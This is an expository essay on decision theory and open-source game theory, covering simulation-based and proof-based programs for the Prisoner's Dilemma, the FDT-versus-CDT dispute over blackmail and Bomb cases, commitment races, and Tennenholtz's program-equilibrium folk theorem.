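Simulating an opponent is simpler than proving something about it, but two programs that begin by simulating each other never finish. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. Jessica Taylor had earlier described a similar program, but hers needs an idealised oracle to supply the opponent's probability of cooperating. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* gives ε-grounded FairBot in a few lines of Python, roughly as follows.

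```
def grounded_fairbot(opponent):
    if random() < epsilon:
        return "cooperate"
    return opponent(grounded_fairbot)
```

Oesterheld compares it to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Here the simulation takes the place of the previous round. Oesterheld generalises the method to turn other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs for a single game, and proves that the programs inherit properties of those strategies.

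When the program meets a copy of itself, it stops immediately with probability ε and otherwise starts a simulation of the copy. The simulated copy also stops with probability ε and otherwise starts another simulation, and so on. The chance that the chain reaches at least *n* simulations is (1 − ε)*ⁿ*, which shrinks towards zero, so the chain ends with probability 1. The average number of simulations is

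$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}(1-\varepsilon)^n=\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

If ε is 5%, each player runs 19 simulations on average, and the chance of needing 100 or more is about 0.6%. The last simulation in the chain always returns "cooperate", because that is the only way to stop. Every program above it copies that move, so both players always cooperate and earn 3, however small ε is.

The program cooperates with an unconditional defector with probability ε, and otherwise runs one simulation and defects. The defector therefore earns 5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε on average. A copy of the program would have earned 3 in its place, so the defector gains nothing by defecting if ε is at most 1/2.

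For the pair to be a program equilibrium, the limit is lower, because an opponent can also defect only some of the time. Suppose it cooperates with probability *p* and chooses independently in each run. The simulating program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*p*, and the opponent averages

$$1+4\varepsilon+(3-5\varepsilon)\,p-(1-\varepsilon)\,p^2$$

At *p* = 1 this equals 3. Lowering *p* slightly raises the average if ε is greater than 1/3 and reduces it if ε is smaller. At ε = 0.4, for example, an opponent that always defects averages 2.6, but one that cooperates five times in six averages about 3.02. So with the standard payoffs, nobody can gain by submitting a different program if ε is at most 1/3.

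A smaller ε protects the program better against defectors but makes it run longer against a copy.

| ε | Average simulations against a copy | Defector's average | Program's average against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1/3** | 2 | 2.33 | 0.67 |
| **10%** | 9 | 1.40 | 0.90 |
| **5%** | 19 | 1.20 | 0.95 |
| **1%** | 99 | 1.04 | 0.99 |

A CDT program defects, so it earns the amounts in the third column, whereas a copy of the simulating program would earn 3. But like FairBot, the simulating program fails to exploit an unconditional cooperator and isn't an updateless agent.

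### What each method requires of the opponent

A proof-based program has to prove something about its opponent's behaviour, which is difficult when the opponent is most kinds of software. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that proofs about a large neural network's output may be difficult or impossible to find. Two programs that would each cooperate if they could prove the other would cooperate could still both defect because neither can find the proof.

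A simulation-based program only needs to run its opponent's code, so it treats any two opponents that act alike the same way, even if one is much harder to analyse. But the opponent has to finish in a reasonable time whenever the program runs it. Quinn exploited this requirement in the 2013 tournament by making simulators run out of time.

The opponent also has to behave the same way in a simulation as in the real game. If it could tell the two apart, for instance by reading a clock, it could cooperate in the simulation, defect in the real game, and earn 5 every time. This trick doesn't work on FairBot, which needs a proof about the opponent's actual move. The simulating program also needs fresh randomness in each run. If every simulation reused the same random number, a chain of simulations that didn't stop at the first step would never stop.

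*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that ε-grounded FairBot and a proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other, and that this pair is also an equilibrium.

Simulation also avoids the trap in the agent-simulates-predictor problem. Suppose a strong UDT agent plays ε-grounded FairBot with ε at 5%. The agent can't work out its opponent's move in advance and treat it as fixed, because the opponent's run usually includes a complete run of the agent, and a proof that traced all of it would be longer than any the agent has time to find. The agent can still work out that its opponent usually copies its move, and that cooperating earns 3 while defecting averages 1.2. It therefore cooperates and keeps its advantage over a CDT program, but only because its opponent has enough computing power to run it.

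## Threats, bargaining and the dispute over fair comparison, 2017 to 2026

The claim that CDT never does better appeared as a remark in an online argument in 2010, and Yudkowsky and Soares put a version of it to academic philosophers in 2017. They wrote that FDT appeared to do better than CDT in every problem where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that problem. They called such problems fair, and said they had been unable to construct an intuitively fair one in which FDT loses to a rival.

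Testing this claim requires knowing which problems count, and they had no formal criterion. Fallenstein's 2014 definition was inadequate because it admits problems that defeat any given procedure. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) later presented FDT in *The Journal of Philosophy*, along with new counterexamples to CDT.

In one of the 2017 examples, a blackmailer has information that would cost both her and the agent $1,000,000 if it came out. She can start a computer program that will publish it unless the agent sends her $1,000, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She predicts how the agent would respond, and starts the program only if she expects the agent to pay.

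A CDT agent that receives the demand pays, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer foresees this and blackmails it. An FDT agent refuses, so a blackmailer who never errs leaves it alone and it loses nothing. If the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay with probability *e*, refusing costs 1,000,000*e* dollars on average. The FDT agent therefore refuses if *e* is below one in a thousand, even after it receives the letter and knows that the prediction was wrong.

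### Agents who have already received the letter

Wolfgang Schwarz, who had refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. One objection is that, among agents who have received the letter, those who follow CDT lose $1,000 and those who follow FDT lose $1,000,000. FDT looks better only if we also count agents who never receive the letter. Schwarz thought it insane to accept ruin when paying a blackmailer $1 would prevent it, even if people who refuse to pay are rarely blackmailed.

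A commenter replied that if the blackmailer never errs, an FDT agent never receives a letter, so the comparison includes an impossible case. Schwarz answered that the predictors in these examples were meant to be fallible, so some FDT agents do get letters. Schwarz agreed that selfish FDT agents often earn more on average across a population, but thought a better test was to compare agents across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems arose. Schwarz added that there was no way to prove this to someone who preferred the other test.

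In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), MacAskill made the same objection with a harsher case, called Bomb. The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. Taking the right box costs $100, and taking the left box, which contains a bomb, means burning to death. A long-dead predictor, who erred only once in a trillion trillion predictions, simulated this person and put the bomb in the left box because she expected them to take the right one. She left a note explaining this.

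CDT recommends paying the $100. FDT recommends taking the left-hand box with the bomb in it, because if the person's procedure returned "left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen this and put no bomb there. Before the prediction, a policy of taking the left-hand box saves $100 and carries a 10⁻²⁴ chance of death, so it is better for anyone who values their life at less than 10²⁶ dollars. MacAskill objected that FDT violates a principle any decision theory should satisfy: an agent who is certain what each act will yield should choose the act that yields the most.

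Demski replied in the comments that UDT gives a clear standard, which is that the best policy has the highest expected value according to the probabilities the agent started with. On this view, a decision problem has to include some account of how agents get into it. Any process that puts people in front of this bomb will give an empty left-hand box to almost everyone who would take it, and we should score agents on the whole process.

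MacAskill had already heard this standard from Demski and doubted that FDT met it. In his example, someone expects to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, then tastes both and prefers hummus. The avocado sandwich seems best by their earlier beliefs, but they should obviously choose hummus. Demski answered that a policy can depend on what the agent learns, so "take whichever you turn out to like" beats "take avocado" even by the earlier beliefs. The updateless policy differs from ordinary updating only in cases like Bomb, where someone else has acted on a prediction of the agent's response.

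As in Newcomb's problem, which agent earns more depends on what we hold fixed when we swap them. CDT earns more if we hold the letter or the bomb fixed, and FDT usually earns more if we hold the predictor fixed.

Schwarz pointed out that a defender of CDT can call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the outcome depends on the contents of the opaque box as well as on the agent's act, and the agent can't control those contents. The word "fair" therefore doesn't settle the dispute. On that reading, FDT doesn't beat CDT in any fair problem.

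Schwarz also described a case called Procreation, in which FDT agents seem to do worse on either reading. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, the man probably wouldn't exist, so he has children if he follows FDT. A CDT agent in his place remains childless and has a better life.

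Procreation has the same structure as drnickbone's version of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor always simulates a TDT agent. The father corresponds to the simulated agent. He follows FDT whatever decision theory his son uses, so a CDT son benefits from his father's choice to have children without making the same choice himself. If the father had used CDT too, he would have had no children.

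### Whether payoffs settle what is rational

Even if FDT agents earned more in every fair problem, that wouldn't show that their choices are rational. MacAskill distinguished a standard for judging acts from a procedure for making decisions. In chess, checkmate determines who has won, but players do better by following rules of thumb than by thinking only about checkmate. CDT is meant as a standard for acts. The argument that FDT agents earn more is about procedures, so it doesn't show that CDT judges acts wrongly.

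The best procedure also depends on the agent's world. If people there burn followers of FDT at the stake, any other procedure would be better. MacAskill suggested applying CDT to dispositions as well as to acts. Defecting can then be the right act in a Prisoner's Dilemma even though the right disposition is a cooperative one, provided that other people can tell who is cooperative.

Schwarz suggested changing the agent's preferences instead of its decision theory. A CDT agent proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in will refuse to pay a blackmailer, and will seldom be blackmailed if this is known. A CDT agent that values its twin's payoff as much as its own will cooperate with it. Such an agent adds the two payoffs together, so with the standard payoffs it values mutual cooperation at 6, mutual defection at 2, and either mixed outcome at 5. Cooperating is therefore better whatever the twin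 does. Engineers could build successful agents this way without giving up CDT, but the agents would no longer have the selfish preferences that the original comparison assumed.

The dispute resumed in the summer of 2026. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* (2026) argued that decision theories are about which choices are wise, not which dispositions are useful or how to program an AI. If a government tortured everyone who believed in FDT, believers would be worse off, but FDT would be no less true. Commenters replied that FDT's defenders make their claim only about fair problems. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026) added that critics of this restriction would never apply the same scrutiny to any other way of making decisions.

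The torture example is a weak argument against FDT, since the torturer punishes a belief and not a choice. But it shows that both sides discount some payoffs. Defenders of FDT have to explain why a predictor's payments count as evidence about rationality when a torturer's punishments don't. They answer that an agent can get the predictor's money just by choosing differently. A causal decision theorist will reply that the agent can no longer do so by the time it chooses.

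*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) proposed separating the question of how to act from the question of which choices are rational. Everyone agrees that an agent who could bind itself in advance to refuse blackmail should do so. Such an agent could therefore make one general commitment now, to act in every future situation as it would have wanted to bind itself to act. This commitment leads to the same choices as FDT without requiring anyone to call those choices rational, so a causal decision theorist can accept it while disagreeing with FDT about the reasons for them.

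Other evidence against CDT doesn't depend on which comparison is fair. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer in which a CDT agent facing a reliable predictor voluntarily takes a bet that loses money on average.

The same post argues that a predictor who acts on what an agent would do is another player in a game. On this view, Bomb resembles a ransomware attack in which the attacker hacks only companies it expects to pay. A company that never pays is therefore safe unless the attacker makes a mistake. The post summarizes the dispute as "Critics judge the branch; defenders judge the policy". In a game, a policy of refusal can lead to losses, and we can calculate when its benefits outweigh them.

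### A program that always names nine

*Funk-tunul’s Legacy; Or, The Legend of the Extortion War* (2019) uses the Nash demand game, in which two agents each name a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each agent earns the number it named. Otherwise both earn nothing.

CDT agents in the story name 5 when they meet each other, though CDT doesn't require this, since 6 and 4 would also be an equilibrium. Then simple programs arrive that always name 9. A CDT agent that recognises one takes its 9 as fixed, names 1 and earns 1. An agent that refuses to accept less than an even split names 5 against the same program and earns nothing.

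| Earnings of | against a program that names 9 | against a CDT agent | against a refuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Program that names 9** | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| **CDT agent** | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| **Refuser** | 0 | 5 | 5 |

When a refuser replaces the CDT agent, it never does better, and it does worse against the program that names 9. But across a population, refusal changes how many programs name 9.

In the story, agents meet at random and those that earn more leave more descendants. If a share *p* of the population uses CDT and everyone else names 9, CDT agents average 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p* and the others average 9*p*. These averages are equal when *p* is 1/5. So the programs that name 9 grow to four fifths of the population, and everyone's average falls to 1.8, from 5 when everyone used CDT.

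If the original population refuses instead, the newcomers earn nothing and soon die out. The refusers earn slightly less while the newcomers are around, then go back to earning 5 each.

Refusal works less well in a mixed population. CDT agents and refusers do equally well against each other, but each CDT agent also collects 1 whenever it meets a program that names 9, so CDT agents multiply faster than refusers as long as any of those programs remain. Refusers limit the spread of these programs, which benefits CDT agents, but get no reward for it. If a few programs that name 9 enter a population, their average payoff is 9 times the fraction of CDT agents in it, while everyone else averages about 5. The newcomers therefore spread if CDT agents make up more than 5/9 of the population and die out if they make up less.

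The story's heroine, Funk-tunul, bargains more aggressively by announcing to other CDT agents that she will name 9, and they give in and name 1. She still names 1 against the programs. When one fifth of the population are CDT agents, she averages 9 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, compared with 1.8 for everyone else. Her descendants name 5 with each other, continue to exploit CDT agents, and wonder whether to defy the programs that name 9.

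Let *p* now be the share of CDT agents, *q* the share of Funk-tunul's descendants and *r* the share of programs that name 9.

| Average earnings of | if the descendants submit | if they defy |
|---|---|---|
| **Funk-tunul's descendants** | 9*p* + 5*q* + *r* | 9*p* + 5*q* |
| **Programs that name 9** | 9*p* + 9*q* | 9*p* |

Defiance always lowers the descendants' payoff by *r*. The story's author wanted defiance to win and admitted in a comment that the algebra didn't show this. A reader replied that defiance does win if the descendants care about their future share of the population. They should then maximise the ratio of their earnings to the programs' earnings, and defiance gives the higher ratio when *r* is less than 9*q* + 5*q*²/*p*. If a fifth of the population uses CDT, this condition holds once the descendants make up about 7%.

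The reader also noted that CDT agents with the same goal seem to behave the same way. Naming 5 against a program causes it to have fewer descendants, and CDT agents take that effect into account. Another reader objected that Funk-tunul wins by announcing her number first, which any clever CDT agent could do. So the story is a good model of how refusal affects a population, but weak evidence for one decision theory over another.

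The theories differ more clearly when designers choose a program after predicting how its opponents will respond. Suppose that designers who foresee refusal submit a program that names 5 instead of 9. Refusing then earns 5, which is 4 more than giving in would have earned. Against a program that would name 9 regardless, refusing earns 1 less than giving in. If a share *d* of opponents would name 5 on foreseeing refusal, refusing does better on average when 4*d* > 1 − *d*, or *d* > 1/5.

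An agent can lose less by refusing only some of the time. If it names 1 slightly less than five times in nine, a program that names 9 averages slightly less than 5, so its designer would have done better to name 5. Against programs that won't change, this policy averages only about 4/9 less than always naming 1, and it does better overall if more than a tenth of opponents respond by switching to 5.

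A UDT agent makes this calculation before it knows which opponent it will face. If it expects enough opponents to respond, it refuses, even when it meets a program that names 9 regardless. A CDT program would earn 1 more against that opponent. If the UDT agent expects too few to respond, it names 1 and ties with CDT.

### Chicken against a program that never swerves

Chicken works the same way, but refusal leads to a larger loss. In one version, winning is worth 2, losing is worth −1, and a crash is worth −10. Against a program that always goes straight, a CDT agent swerves and gets −1. An agent that refuses to give way also goes straight and gets −10.

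Suppose again that some opponents go straight only if they expect the agent to swerve. If they expect resistance, they accept a fair arrangement in which the cars' labels determine who goes straight, and each driver averages 1/2. The agent gains 1.5 by deterring such an opponent, but loses 9 by resisting one that goes straight regardless. Always resisting is therefore worthwhile only if at least six out of seven opponents would be deterred.

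Here too, the agent doesn't have to resist every time. If it goes straight with probability *x*, a program that never swerves averages 2 − 12*x*. The fair arrangement, which is worth 1/2, is more attractive to that program when *x* is above 1/8, so the agent needs to resist only slightly more than one time in eight.

| Policy | Loss against an opponent that won't change | Gain from deterring an opponent | Share of opponents that must respond |
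|---|---|---|---|
| **Number game, always refuse** | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| **Number game, refuse just over 4/9 of the time** | 0.44 | 4 | 10% |
| **Chicken, always go straight** | 9 | 1.5 | 86% |
| **Chicken, go straight just over 1/8 of the time** | 1.13 | 1.5 | 43% |

CDT does best in both games against an opponent that nobody can influence. The case for refusing depends on how many opponents chose their program because of how others would respond. An agent can't tell this from the payoffs or from its opponent's program, since a program written to exploit agents that give in may be identical to one written at random.

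### Commitment races and prior beliefs

If opponents give way to a firm commitment, each agent wants to commit first. Daniel Kokotajlo called this the commitment races problem in 2019. In Chicken, an agent that thinks carefully about its opponent may discover that the opponent has already committed to going straight. It then does best to swerve, so it might have been better off committing before it found out. This gives agents a reason to commit early, when they know least, but if both commit to going straight, they will crash.

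In a program game, a program can in effect commit early without moving first in time, by fixing its move after very little computation. A program that computes for longer can then work out that move and respond to it. A commenter on *Funk-tunul's Legacy* noted that UDT agents can lose the number game to a human for this reason. The human can't simulate the agent, but expects the agent to work out the human's choice and respond. So the human names 9, and the agent works this out and names 1.

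An updateless agent chooses its whole policy in advance, so it can decide not to reward such behaviour, and learning about its opponent can't then weaken its position. But the policy it chooses depends on what it believed at the start.

Suppose an updateless agent is about to play Chicken against a program with different code. It believes that if it commits to going straight, its opponent will swerve with probability *y* and otherwise go straight too. Its expected payoff from going straight is then 2*y* − 10(1 − *y*) = 12*y* − 10. If it commits to swerving, it expects its opponent to go straight, which gives it −1. It therefore commits to going straight if *y* is above 3/4. Two such agents that each start with *y* at 80% will both commit to going straight and both get −10. Each has chosen the best policy given its own beliefs, and neither will change course after reading the other's code.

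Critics of updatelessness generalized this argument in 2024. An agent that never updates gets the highest expected value according to its prior beliefs, but those beliefs may be badly wrong. This is especially true of its beliefs about other agents, whose possible strategies are very complicated. Responding to what it learns would correct its mistakes but also let others exploit it. No amount of updating removes this trade-off for every set of prior beliefs. Agents that begin with enough confidence in one another can still cooperate, so a race isn't inevitable.

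One participant replied that agents could be designed to make it safe for others to learn about them. Each program would first look for a joint policy that both consider fair. If they disagreed, each would limit what the other could gain by holding out. Suppose one agent in the number game thinks that it deserves 6 and the other thinks that an even split is fair. The second agent could name 4 slightly less than five times in six and 5 the rest of the time. The first would then average just under 5, so it would gain nothing by demanding 6, and the second would average about 3.3. Together they would lose about a sixth of the total, rather than all of it as they would if the second always named 5.

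The critic answered that other agents might instead punish anyone whose idea of fairness is too far from their own. Whether insisting on an even split is wise then depends, again, on which agents one expects to meet. The proposal greatly reduces the losses from disagreement when both sides use something like it, but it can't guarantee that they will.

In 2023, Dai included commitment races in a list of unsolved problems with UDT. The list also includes the hidden CDT minority and the broader problem that game theory is more confusing for UDT agents than for CDT agents. Another problem is that UDT assumes agents don't have preferences that refer specifically to themselves, but humans seem to have such preferences, such as caring more about their own welfare than about a copy's. UDT also turns questions about what to believe when there may be many copies of oneself into questions about preference,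 without explaining where those preferences come from. It assumes that an agent can read its own source code, which people can't do. The last problem is how to define what would happen if an agent's procedure returned something else.

In the discussion, Dai recalled that UDT had looked like a clearer advance at first, because it seemed to solve several problems at once and nobody knew how long the remaining ones would stay open. One researcher was more optimistic. He or she described agents that start by demanding their best possible outcome and gradually lower their demands until some group of them can guarantee a result. An agent that lowers its demands slowly gets more from an opponent that concedes faster. The right speed depends on the agent's prior beliefs, and the researcher argued that no theory could avoid this dependence.

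The argument uses the game of Chicken and supposes that an ideal theory determines a unique outcome for every game. When two followers of the theory play each other, the outcome has to treat them alike, for example by having them toss a shared coin to decide who goes straight. Each then averages 1/2. A follower of a sensible theory also swerves against a rock that always goes straight, so the rock gets 2. A rock therefore does better against a follower of the ideal theory than another follower would.

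Dai didn't think this resolved the puzzle about the hidden minority, because a rock isn't a decision theory. But the argument is still an obstacle to claiming that one procedure always does best when procedures are compared by replacement. Such a procedure would have to crash into the rock often enough to remove the rock's advantage, and would then do worse than CDT against rocks that nobody put there on purpose.

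### Programs that are almost copies

The last item on Dai's list affects even the Prisoner's Dilemma between similar agents, the case where FDT seemed most secure. An FDT agent cooperates with an exact copy, but it is less clear what it should do if the other agent's decision procedure differs slightly from its own.

MacAskill doubted that there is always a fact about whether two things run the same procedure. His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. The two calculators compute different things if the sign means "negative" in both countries, but the same thing in different notation if it means "positive" abroad. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* raised a related problem about near-copies. If one mathematical function had returned a different output, which is impossible, it is unclear whether a slightly different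 function would have too.

A more specific argument starts from the fact that no real agent can run FDT exactly. Each has to approximate it with limited computing power, and two agents will usually do this in different ways. We can draw the ideal theory as a node in a causal graph, with an arrow to each agent's approximation and an arrow from each approximation to that agent's move. When one agent imagines changing the output of its own approximation, the other agent's approximation and move stay the same. The first agent therefore treats the other's move as fixed and defects, as a CDT agent would. The other agent does the same, and both earn 1.

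Conditional probabilities avoid this problem. The agent estimates how likely the other agent is to cooperate given its own cooperation, rather than what its output would bring about. Both agents approximate the same ideal, so one agent's choice is evidence about the other's.

For example, suppose two agents each follow ideal FDT's recommendation 90% of the time, with independent errors, and neither knows in advance whether that recommendation is to cooperate or defect. They make the same move if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%.

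| Expected earnings from | Cooperating | Defecting |
|---|---|---|
| **Treating the other move as fixed at even odds** | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| **Using conditional probabilities** | 2.46 | 1.72 |

With the standard payoffs, the agent that uses conditional probabilities cooperates as long as each approximation is right more than about 83% of the time, whereas the other version cooperates only if the programs are the same.

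Defenders of the original version can reply that the two agents might run FDT exactly on problems as simple as the Prisoner's Dilemma and approximate it only on harder ones. The agents might also agree on a standard method of approximation, although even a small difference in how they applied it would break the connection. Or each could reason that the other is trying to follow the same ideal, and treat its own choice as partly determining what that ideal recommends. Nobody has worked out how to make this last idea precise.

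Conditional probabilities don't guarantee cooperation either. If two agents started from different principles and developed separately, their choices may be only weakly correlated, in which case both will defect. Using correlations can also mislead an agent. In Troll Bridge, an agent decides not to cross because of a proof about its own behaviour. Supporters of the original version think that version gives the right answer here and conditional probabilities give the wrong one.

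*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* suggests a compromise that avoids asking whether two procedures are really the same. The agent starts with CDT's choice, then looks for a mapping between its decisions and some other process, using ordinary methods such as comparing code or testing both on many inputs. The two calculators pass this test because adding or removing a minus sign turns one's output into the other's. If the agent finds a mapping that probably holds and can use it to do better, it abandons CDT's choice.

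Against a near-copy that will defect unless the mapping holds, cooperating earns 3 if the mapping holds and 0 if it doesn't, while defecting earns 1 either way. The agent therefore cooperates if it is more than one third confident in the mapping. If it finds no mapping, it does whatever CDT recommends, so it has no advantage over CDT against opponents whose similarity it can't detect.

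## Causal reasoners who choose programs, 2004 to 2026

A CDT program does badly in most of these games because it treats its opponent's move as fixed when it runs. But someone has to choose which program to submit, and that person can use CDT too. Game theorists studied this choice before the first formal updateless agents appeared, and found that a designer who reasons causally can have good reason to submit a program that cooperates. So part of the gain in the earlier examples may come from readable, binding code rather than from the decision procedure.

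### Choosing a program instead of a move

van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, trace the idea to a 1988 paper by Howard. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gave it a formal definition and its name. He began with an observation of the mathematician John von Neumann, that a computer program is both a set of instructions to run and a file that other programs can read. Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma uses both roles.

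```
if my_program == other_program:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

This is the two-player form of CliqueBot. If both designers submit it, the texts match and each earns 3. If one submits anything else, the texts differ and the other designer's program defects, so the designer who switched earns at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

A causal designer can use Lewis's formula for CDT to choose a program. Each hypothesis *K* in the formula specifies the other player's program, whose move depends on the text it reads, so the designer's choice has a causal effect on that move. When an agent chooses a move directly, each *K* instead specifies the other player's move, and defecting earns more under every hypothesis.

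Suppose the designer thinks the other program is CliqueBot with probability *p* and an unconditional defector otherwise. Submitting CliqueBot earns 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* on average, and submitting a defector earns 1, so CliqueBot is better for any *p* above zero. Both programs earn 5 against an unconditional cooperator.

Two causal designers may still both submit defectors and earn 1 if each is certain that the other will submit one, because neither then expects to gain from submitting CliqueBot. Two UDT designers who are exact copies avoid this because each considers what happens if both submit CliqueBot. UDT therefore keeps an advantage in choosing between equilibria, at least when the designers are copies.

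CliqueBot also requires the designers to agree on every character of the code. If ten versions are equally popular, two designers who choose independently match one time in ten and average only 1.2 each. Two bounded FairBots can earn 3 each even if their code differs. Since no program can earn more than 3 against a FairBot, a causal designer who expects to meet one has good reason to submit another.

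### What the designer has that the agent lacks

The causal designer benefits because the other program reads the submitted text before it moves and because nobody can change the text afterwards. The next table shows what happens without these two features, when the players are exact copies of each other.

| What each player chooses | Two CDT players earn | Two UDT players earn |
|---|---|---|
| **A move** | 1 each | 3 each |
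| **A program that the other program reads** | 3 each, if they expect conditional cooperation | 3 each |
| **A program that nobody reads** | 1 each | 3 each |
| **A program that its designer can secretly replace after the other has read it** | 1 each | 3 each |

In the last two rows, a CDT designer's final choice has no effect on the other program's move, so the designer chooses a defector.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved a general version of this point. Suppose each player can replace any program with one that looks the same to the opponent but makes whatever move the player chooses. Then, without randomisation, the program equilibria have exactly the same outcomes as the equilibria of the original game.

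In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if either program cooperates, the player who chose it can replace it with a look-alike that defects. The opponent receives the same information as before, so it makes the same move. Defecting earns more against either move, so the replacement is profitable. The original pair therefore wasn't an equilibrium, which leaves mutual defection as the only possible one.

Defenders of updateless theories can reply that the causal designer succeeds only because the game lets it commit in advance, and that agents often have to act without a prior commitment. A UDT agent facing its copy then still cooperates, while a CDT agent defects even though it may prefer that both copies had been rewritten earlier to cooperate.

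In Newcomb's problem, too, timing determines whether the theories differ. If the predictor reads the program after the designer submits it, a CDT designer submits a one-boxer. If the predictor has already made its forecast by studying the designer, the program can't affect what is in the opaque box, so a CDT designer submits a two-boxer. A UDT designer submits a one-boxer in both cases. Letting a CDT agent commit to a program therefore removes its disadvantage only for predictions made after it commits.

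A defender of CDT can answer that this shows the value of commitments, which nobody disputes. Economists already study many commitment devices, and *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* lists program equilibrium alongside legal contracts and price-matching clauses. If each of a few sellers promises to match its competitors' prices, charging the monopoly price can become the dominant strategy for all of them, and this works for sellers who reason causally. On this view, Slepnev's examples added a commitment device to the Prisoner's Dilemma, much as the 2010 critic said they had added a communication channel.

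Much of the dispute is about what a decision theory should evaluate. CDT recommends defecting when it evaluates acts and holds the other player's move fixed, but it can recommend a conditional cooperator when it evaluates programs and holds the other program fixed. UDT evaluates policies, even for an agent that is already running. The two sides agree about every payoff in the table but disagree about whether an agent that never had a chance to commit should act as if it had.

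This defence of CDT is awkward because it means CDT recommends that a causal designer hand the decision to a program that does not use CDT. Dai's hidden-minority game is an exception because nobody can read the program.

### Which payoffs programs can sustain

Mutual cooperation is only one of many program equilibria. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any payoffs the players could produce by choosing their moves independently, with or without randomisation, as long as each player gets at least their minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the other players can force on them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1, because the best reply to defection is to defect.

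The result is a folk theorem, a name economists use for similar results about repeated games. Players in a repeated game punish a deviation in later rounds, but Tennenholtz's programs can punish it in a single round because they read it in each other's code.

1. Choose the target payoffs, and write down the strategy each player must follow to produce them.
2. For each player, write down the strategies that the others would use to hold that player to the minimax payoff.
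3. Put all of this into one program, which every designer submits. Each copy receives a number that tells it which player it is.
4. The program compares the other texts with its own. If they all match, it plays its part in the target. If one differs, it plays its part in punishing that player.

A designer who submits anything else gets at most the minimax payoff, so nobody gains by switching. With the standard payoffs, the equilibria include these:

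| First player cooperates | Second player cooperates | First player earns | Second player earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always** | Always | 3 | 3 |
| **Always** | Two thirds of the time | 2 | 3.67 |
| **Always** | One third of the time | 1 | 4.33 |
| **Never** | Never | 1 | 1 |

A causal designer who expects the program in the third row can earn at most 1, by submitting it, even as the first player. Readable code therefore lets causal designers cooperate but leaves them with a bargaining problem. Updateless agents have the same problem when they differ from each other.

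The theorem relies on identical texts, which makes it as fragile as CliqueBot. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* examines how many of these payoffs remain achievable if programs simulate each other instead. Oesterheld's 2018 program can't simply be extended to three players. Each run would stop at once with probability ε and otherwise start two more, producing 2(1 − ε) new runs on average. If ε is below 1/2, this average exceeds one and the simulations may never end.

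Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1.

1. Count how many numbers come before the first one below ε.
2. If there are none, make an opening move without simulating anyone.
3. Otherwise, simulate every player at each earlier stage, by running their programs on the same sequence with some of its first numbers removed.
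4. Treat the simulated moves as the history of a repeated game, and respond to them.

Removing numbers shortens the count, so the simulations always end. Many of them are duplicates, so the programs can save a lot of time by storing the results. These programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player strictly more than the minimax payoff. They can also use the shared numbers to coordinate. In Chicken, for example, two of them can in effect toss a coin to decide who goes straight.

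If each program has its own private random numbers, programs that simulate each other can sustain fewer outcomes. In the paper's example, three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, they get 10 each. If any defect, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each and everyone else gets nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer, and if two hire lawyers, every pirate gets 9 whatever the third does. Each pirate's minimax payoff is therefore at most 9, so Tennenholtz's programs can sustain 10 each.

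Suppose the first pirate submits a program that defects with probability 3/4, based on a random number that stays the same throughout another pirate's simulations. Each of the other pirates sees the program defect in every simulation or in none. What they see is independent of what the program does in the real game, because they simulate it with their own random numbers.

If the other two respond to a simulated defection by hiring lawyers, there is a 9/16 chance that both do so, and the first pirate then gets 9. Otherwise it gets 14 if it defects and 10 if it cooperates, an average of 13. Its overall average is 10.75, or 10.66 if the other two respond by defecting instead. Both averages are above 10, so three of these simulating programs can't sustain full cooperation.

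The paper also shows that no other simulation-based design recovers the whole folk theorem without shared randomness. The full theorem does hold for these programs in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's move, except for payoffs exactly at the minimax level. The outcomes a causal designer can achieve with robust programs therefore depend on details such as whether the programs have access to the same coin toss.

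### Programs that surprise their designers

To compare programs by their consequences, a designer has to know those consequences. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) argue in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that this is harder than it looks. If designers can't predict the result of one game between two fully specified programs, it makes little sense to assume they have reached an equilibrium.

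Their main examples are two programs that search for proofs of at most *k* characters. DupocBot defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, so it is the same program as the bounded FairBot. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. CupodBot seems friendlier because it cooperates by default.

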